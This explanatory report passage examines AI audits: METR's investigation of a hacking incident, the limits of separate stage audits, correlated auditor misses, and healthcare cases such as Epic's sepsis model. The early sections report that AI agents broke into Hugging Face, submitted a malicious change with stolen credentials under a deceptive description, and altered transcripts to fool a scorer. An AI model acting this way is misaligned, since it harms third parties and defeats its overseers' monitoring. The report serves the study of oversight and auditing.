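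METR tested how complete the larger collection was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. (For comparison, finding the agents that wrote all 100 messages would give 95% confidence of covering at least 97%.) Most transcripts had small gaps, though, and METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the examined transcripts, and METR could not rule out alterations it had missed.

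Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR checked what it could by hand but expected that other errors remained.

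GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

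These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board and the rough order of events are fairly reliable, because METR could count messages and trace them to their authors. Hugging Face's own account also supports the date the attack ended. Claims about what the agents wanted are less reliable, because they rest on passages that an unreliable reader selected from a huge amount of text.

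Even so, METR's investigation changed the public account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had first said that the agents thought it might hold the answers to the test. METR found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, and that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed it would reject answers that they had obtained improperly, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on.

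### Was the investigation independent?

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Fortune (2026) reports complaints about the six days and about a scope that left out the agents' earlier break-outs. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. He wanted to know what the company knew and when.

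Part of METR's defence is that OpenAI was more open than these terms suggest. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions during a busy period and twice expanded the data when METR found it inadequate. METR also argues that involving outsiders early is very valuable, calls the exercise an excellent precedent and stands by its substantive conclusions.

The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a future incident. They say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages were softened as a result. METR faced this pressure even though it took no fees.

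The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cotra herself said, according to Jackson and Ford, that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in investigators or share data. The report deserves a fair amount of trust on what the agents did, and it contains plenty that OpenAI had no obvious reason to want published. But it offers almost no independent evidence on whether OpenAI acted responsibly, because the company put that question out of scope. Citing the investigation as clearing OpenAI therefore overstates what it covered.

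### Did California law require OpenAI to report the attack?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED had already reached the same conclusion, saying that the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

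The text of the law only partly supports those reasons. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or injury | No. Nobody has reported a death or injury. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not. The law reserves "catastrophic" for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. |
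| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, for the same reason as the first. |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable. |

The last kind does not require harm, so KQED's first reason is too broad. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this kind, and only to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but the agents also deceived OpenAI, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

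There are still good arguments that the law did not require a report. METR found that when agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their records, the reason they gave was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. A lawyer could reasonably dispute whether a test scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't say how to measure that. The break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July might make a stronger case that a report was required, but METR wasn't allowed to examine them.

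The claim therefore accurately describes the state's position and is a defensible reading of the law, but the text doesn't settle the question. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, when there was much less public evidence about deception.

After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Getting that information to independent auditors would take a further change, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records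 law, and the yearly summaries it requires from 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

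## Faults that separate stage audits miss

A company can hire one auditor to examine how it trained a model, another to check the model it runs, and a third to study how that model affects people. Even if all three do their jobs properly and find no faults, someone who reads their reports together may still reach a false conclusion about the whole system.

### One lending model and three clean reports

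Suppose an online lender uses a model to predict how likely an applicant is to miss payments. One input is the number of months the applicant has spent in their current job. If an applicant leaves that question blank, the web form sends the model a zero. The model then rates the applicant as riskier, as if they had just started their job. Retired and self-employed people often leave the question blank, so the lender turns too many of them away.

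The lender hires three auditors in 2026:

1. In January, the training auditor finds that the data behind version 1 of the model are lawful and accurate. Engineers had removed past applications with missing answers and had documented this, which is reasonable if the live model never receives such applications.
2. In April, the inference auditor sends complete test applications straight to the model. The lender is running the version it claims to run, and the scores are correct.
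3. In July, the deployment auditor looks at loans made since January and finds that borrowers miss payments about as often as the lender predicted.

All three findings are correct. But if 600 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants leave the question blank, and the zero cuts their approval rate from 70% to 40%, the lender wrongly refuses 180 people a month. Its overall approval rate is 68.2% instead of 70%, which nobody is likely to notice, and the refused applicants leave no repayment record for the deployment auditor to check.

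The fault is in the form software, which was outside every auditor's scope. The auditors also missed it because two of them relied on unchecked assumptions. The training auditor assumed that incomplete applications would never reach the model, and the deployment auditor assumed that the inference auditor had tested the model on some.

Separate audits can also miss faults when the model changes between them. Suppose the lender retrained the model in March on records bought from another company. The January audit covers version 1 and the April audit covers version 2, so nobody has checked whether the lender had the right to use the new records. The July repayment figures are also weak evidence about version 2, because borrowers usually take months to fall behind.

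### Do the findings connect?

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes a way to find such gaps. The analyst describes each study in five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. One study's conclusion can serve as the next study's premise only if all five match, or if separate evidence covers the difference. The lender's audits look like this:

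| Field | Training audit | Inference audit | Deployment audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 1 and its data | Version 2 | Lending decisions by both versions |
| Population | Past borrowers with complete records | Test applicants with complete forms | Applicants whom the lender approved |
| Conditions | Stored records | Direct connection to the model | Live website |
| Outcome | Lawful, accurate data | Correct scores | Missed payments |
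| Period | Loans made before 2026 | April 2026 | January to July 2026 |

The terms "the lending model" and "applicants" would be accurate in all three reports, but they would hide most of these differences. The clearest example is the population row, where no column includes people who left a question blank and were refused.

Findings can fail to combine even when all five fields match. In one of Reynolds's examples, several AI systems draft legal memos. One study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. Another, using the same systems and requests, finds that human reviewers catch 90% of the defects. It is tempting to put the two results together to predict how many final memos will be defective. Write *B* for the benchmark score, *D* for the state of the draft and *Z* for the state of the final memo. The correct calculation is:

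$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B)$$

The review study gives only *P*(*Z* | *D*), the chance of a defective memo given the draft, averaged over all the systems. This average can safely be used for a particular system if its benchmark score doesn't help predict how well review will work once *D* is known. But high-scoring systems might mostly fail by leaving out an important case, which reviewers rarely notice, while low-scoring systems invent citations that any reviewer would catch. If a high-scoring system makes defective drafts 10% of the time, an average catch rate of 90% implies that 1% of its final memos are defective. If reviewers catch only half of that system's defects, the true figure is 5%.

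Anyone can compare the five fields, but spotting this second problem requires knowledge of how the systems fail and how reviewers work. It also requires reports that break down results by type of defect, because an average catch rate does not show differences between types.

Some companies do make this kind of leap. Reynolds cites sellers that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents. A later test found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

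### Faults between working parts

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most audits examine either a model alone or a finished application from the outside, and overlook how the parts in between interact. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and a language model responds accordingly. A passing complaint becomes a formal report, although each part did roughly what its maker intended. Different firms may run those parts, and each firm can usually see only its own.

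Two AI companies have described real faults of this sort. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed its programming tool, Claude Code, to discard the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made the tool discard it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug arose where the tool's handling of context, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning met. It got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after users complained.

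The other case involved training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small trial with users went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

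These reviews show that testers with far more access than most auditors get can still miss such faults. Because the reviews were internal, they don't show how often independent auditors miss them.

### Few audits of whole systems exist yet

Aviation has audited how parts work together since the 1960s, but it still had a disaster of this type. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic flight-control software called MCAS forced their noses down. An international review panel found that the approval process had not evaluated MCAS as a "complete and integrated function", according to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*.

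Davis and colleagues begin their scoping review with those crashes, then look for equivalent audits of AI. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, which gave 4,259 documents before they removed duplicates. Only 58 described or discussed an audit that looked at connections beyond the model. Of those 58:

- 38 (65.5%) proposed or outlined an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.
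- 26 (44.8%) used the word "auditor", usually without giving the auditor's position, qualifications or skills.
- 15 (25.9%) discussed situations in which outside suppliers took part.
- Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

The review sorts connections into those between parts of one system, those between a system and its surroundings, and those between two AI systems. The lender's fault is a simple case of a bad connection between parts. An auditor could find it by checking compatibility, meaning whether connected parts work together, but only six of the 58 documents covered that, while 40 covered technical performance. Some claimed to audit a system but measured only the accuracy of its model.

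Audits of two connected AI systems usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one system to the other.

The review probably underrepresents commercial audits, because Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases and included only documents in English. Its data are also two years old. Still, the shortage of completed audits with a named auditor is striking, because the researchers chose these documents for covering more than the model.

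### When auditors miss the same fault

When three auditors all look for the same fault, one may catch what the others miss. If each misses 20% of faults and their errors are unrelated, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if only one of them examines the relevant part, the combined miss rate is still 20%, and for the lender's form software it was 100%.

Auditors who look for the same fault may all miss it for the same reason. Suppose the lender asks all three auditors to check how the system handles blank answers, and gives each the same technical guide. If the guide wrongly says that the website rejects incomplete forms, all three may accept this without testing it.

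*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, published by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander in September 2026, gives a formula for such shared-cause misses. If one reviewer misses a fault with probability *p*ᴬ, another misses it with probability *p*ᴮ, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

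When both have the same miss rate *p*, this becomes:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With no correlation, the result is *p*². With perfect correlation it is *p*, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

For larger groups, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. With probability *γ*, a shared cause makes every reviewer miss the fault. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability *q*. For *k* reviewers:

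$$P(\text{all miss}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q^k$$

Suppose each auditor misses 20% of faults and half of those misses have a shared cause. Then *γ* is 10%, and *q* must be about 11.1% to bring each auditor's total to 20%. The chance that all three miss a fault is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%, which is more than twelve times the 0.8% chance for independent auditors. Adding more auditors barely helps, because the chance that they all miss a fault cannot fall below 10%.

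This floor depends on an assumption that is hard to check. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often a large group will all fail. Perhaps some faults are just harder to find than others, and no single cause makes every reviewer miss them. The last column of the table models this possibility with a beta distribution of difficulty, using the same individual miss rate and correlation between pairs as the worked example.

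| Number of auditors | Chance all miss: independent | Chance all miss: half of misses have a shared cause | Chance all miss: faults vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 9 | Under 0.0001% | 10.0% | 2.7% |

The last two columns are identical for two auditors, so researchers need panels of at least three to tell the explanations apart. Three auditors do far worse than independence predicts in both columns, but adding auditors helps much more if the problem is difficulty.

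### How strong is the correlation in practice?

The best measurements come from AI models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

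$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%. The first five models provided about 90% of the panel's independent information.

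Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Labelling sentences is also much simpler than auditing a company. The result gives good reason to doubt that three AI-assisted audits are independent just because the auditors use models from different companies, but it can't be used to estimate how correlated the audits' errors are.

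Human reviewers can have correlated errors too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

By one calculation, if an internal audit team's AI agent came from the same model family as the agent it audited, the team would find and report just 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure needs care because it comes from assumed parameters, not measurement. The calculation assumes a 10% miss rate and that 90% of misses have a shared cause, which gives the auditing agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault that the audited agent missed. It also assumes a 60% chance that the team reports what it catches. Other parameter values from the same source give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out any testing by the human team and doesn't penalize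 false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would do very well.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI agents and measuring whether auditors with more in common miss the same faults more often. Until someone does that, a company that hires several auditors should at least ask which AI models, tests and company records the auditors share.

### Joining the audits together

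The easiest remedy is to put version identifiers in every report so that readers can check whether they match. Brundage and colleagues would include the model version, safety configuration and deployment route among an audit's validity conditions. The identifiers would reveal the lender's March retraining to anyone who compared the January and April reports. Attested evidence could prove that the identifiers are genuine. But they have to cover the surrounding software as well as the weights, and two reports with identical identifiers can still both leave out the web form.

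A direct test of the whole system can fill some of those gaps. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the new evidence bypasses the chain of earlier findings. An auditor could submit pairs of applications through the lender's website, identical except that one leaves the job question blank, and would probably find the fault in an afternoon. However, the auditor has to think of leaving it blank. Anthropic also tested its whole product, but its bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

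Someone also needs to be responsible for the connections. Brundage and colleagues would give this job to a lead auditor, who combines the evidence and makes sure specialist subcontractors cover everything in scope. Financial auditing already works this way. In June 2022, the PCAOB (2022), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, strengthened its rules for audits that involve several firms. The rules apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Unanimous PCAOB Adopts Standards to Strengthen Lead Auditors Supervision of Other Auditors*.

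Appointing a lead auditor doesn't guarantee good supervision. When the PCAOB adopted the rules, its chair said inspections and enforcement cases still pointed to failures by some lead auditors, according to Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Adopts Measure for Lead Auditor Oversight of Other Auditors*. A lead auditor could even make specialists more likely to miss the same faults by giving them all the same company documents and AI tool. It would be better for the lead to divide up the questions but have specialists gather separate evidence on the most important ones.

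Brundage and colleagues argue for organisation-wide audits because an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the company. An audit limited to the public product would miss a riskier internal model. It would also miss carelessly stored model weights, even if the public service is well protected, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

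These audits need much more time and access, and they still cover only one organisation. If the lender bought its model from another firm, even a thorough audit of the lender might reveal little about the training data. The supplier would have to take part, and Davis and colleagues found the least progress on supplier participation.

The most demanding remedy is a written safety argument for the whole system, often called a safety case. It states the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. For the lender, one smaller claim would be that every application reaches the model in the form it was trained to handle. Missing evidence for that claim would be hard to overlook. Brundage and colleagues call for research into a version that covers an entire AI company.

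Boeing had to produce something similar before the 737 MAX could fly again. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a document explaining how Boeing's hazard analyses for the whole aircraft fitted together with those for its separate systems. The advisory board also accepted an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, nearly two years after the first crash.

A company normally writes its own safety argument, which can omit hazards the company never considered. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report covered only the harms that Anthropic's document addressed. An independent auditor should therefore be free to add claims to the argument as well as check existing ones.

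Nobody has measured how many faults any of these remedies would catch. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that measuring how failures build up would require known faults at each stage, to separate inherited problems from new ones. The same experiment could test the remedies, as long as some faults were planted in the connections between stages, such as a form that turns a blank into a zero.

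## Evidence from healthcare

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can compare a medical model's predictions with later outcomes. In most other fields, nobody finds out how many faults a review missed. The best-documented case is a model from Epic Systems. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used the company's record-keeping software.

### The Epic sepsis model

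Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. Epic's sepsis model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and alerted staff if the score passed a threshold the hospital chose. Epic developed and tested the model on about 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, nobody had independently validated it at the time.

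*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The study measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using AUC (also called AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance). The model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

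At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they reassessed patients at every high score to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case.

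Doctors had already spotted many of these cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 whom the model missed and doctors treated late. The model therefore flagged only about a fifth of the patients who most needed an early warning.

Epic's figures were higher mainly because it measured something different. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after treatment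 began. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic didn't use the definition that matters to patients.

This was the first of the four kinds of failure, in which no independent audit took place. Epic had reviewed its own product, and the first outsiders to publish a large test found the problem. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, even their study was closer to a second-party review than an independent audit, because Michigan Medicine was an Epic customer.

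### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

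The AUC covers every possible threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain why it was low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model was already missing two thirds of cases and would have missed at least that many. The 183 patients could have benefited, but the model flagged about 38 stays for each of them. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, but an association alone doesn't show that the model caused the reduction.

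In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) cite other tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

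Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Three research teams published tests of it in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied it in live use at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it silently, without showing clinicians the scores, at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle and colleagues did the same at three hospitals in the Tufts system.

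| Study | Encounters | Retrained locally? | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions of Epic's model on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's results roughly match Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the evidence supported the company's claims.

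Most alerts are still wrong, partly because sepsis is rare among the patients the model scores. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The four-system study excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model flagged 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

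Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold.

The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues compared three standard definitions on the same patients, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. With Sepsis-3, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Some of the model's measured performance may therefore come from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

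The biggest disagreement is about how to score a model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. The AUCs in the table are based on one result per hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. By this measure, the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. They argue that scoring whole stays overstates the model's accuracy, partly because patients without sepsis often go home within hours, leaving little time for a false alarm.

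Scoring each prediction lowered the AUC less in the other two studies, where it was 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours at the four health systems. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. The method may too, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. A hospital should ask for both measures, because the per-prediction AUC is closer to what a nurse experiences on a shift, while the other shows how often the model flags the right patients at some point.

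How a hospital handles repeated alerts also matters. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a time after the first, which reduces the workload but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts. An auditor who tested the model without the hospital's silencing rule would miss this drop.

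None of the three studies measured whether the new version saves lives. In the four-system study, live alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases didn't change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The two silent tests avoided the problem.

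Epic acted on the first version's weaknesses, but many customers were slower to switch. According to Dutta and colleagues, 125 healthcare organisations were using the old version in May 2025 and 78 were using the new one. For those 125, the failure was now closer to the fourth kind, because researchers had reported the fault nearly four years earlier.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

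US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of risk scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

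The software didn't use race as an input. It aimed to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. One way to test such a score for bias is to ask whether Black and White patients with the same score *R* have the same average outcome *Y*:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

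The software roughly passed when the outcome *Y* was cost, since Black patients at the median score cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. It failed when *Y* was health, because at the threshold for automatic selection Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

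The two results are consistent because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Possible reasons include practical barriers to getting care, distrust of doctors and discrimination. More accurate cost predictions would not have removed the bias, because the costs reflected unequal treatment.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. The table describes the patients each model ranked in its top 3%.

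| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on ordinary measures of accuracy, so an auditor who checked only those would have had little reason to object to any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled when the target changed from cost to illness. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and they would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band.

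This was the second kind of failure, an examination that was too narrow. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten of the most widely used products, including this one, but it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Even if its figures were correct, they didn't measure whether the sickest patients got help.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they knew what the software had been trained to predict and could link its scores to patients' medical records. They didn't need the model's weights. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they published.

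The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A trial version that predicted a mix of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, which shows that the fault could be fixed. The paper describes plans to use this work in a later version of the product, but does not show that every hospital received the fix.

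### What regulators check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Healthcare Brew (2025) notes that this route doesn't normally require clinical data. An FDA clearance is a decision by an independent body, but it often doesn't address whether the device works on a particular hospital's patients.

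*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

Recalls were most common soon after clearance. An estimated 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The rate of first recalls fell to about 1.5% a year in the second and third years. Better testing before sale might have caught the problems that surfaced in the first year.

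The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The link is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), but it doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. The validation data came from the FDA's public summaries, which may leave out tests that a maker ran.

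The odds of a recall were also 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Their devices may also be more widely sold, so more users would notice faults.

Recall figures are a poor measure of how many faults the FDA misses. A device with no recall may be sound, or nobody may have checked it. A recall doesn't show whether the original review was too narrow or reached the wrong conclusion. Of the 182 recall events, 108 were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of these open recalls may be examples of the fourth kind of failure, but a recall can also stay open while the maker corrects the last few units.

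In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate to assess products before sale. They review the maker's technical documents and clinical evidence, and audit its quality system at least once a year. This is closer to an independent audit than a 510(k) clearance is, but the maker supplies most of the evidence, and the notified body doesn't retest the product at each hospital that buys it.

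### How many hospitals test on their own patients

Local testing is therefore mostly up to hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) presents the US government's analysis of a survey that 51% of eligible hospitals answered in 2024. Of the 2,080 hospitals that gave a clear answer, 71% used predictive AI connected to their patient records. Those hospitals were asked how many of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

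| Type of check (about 1,587 hospitals, 2024) | All or most models | At least a few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The "don't know" answers may be the most worrying. About 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, while five times as many answered that they didn't know. The respondent was usually the chief information officer or someone else who knew the hospital's technology well.

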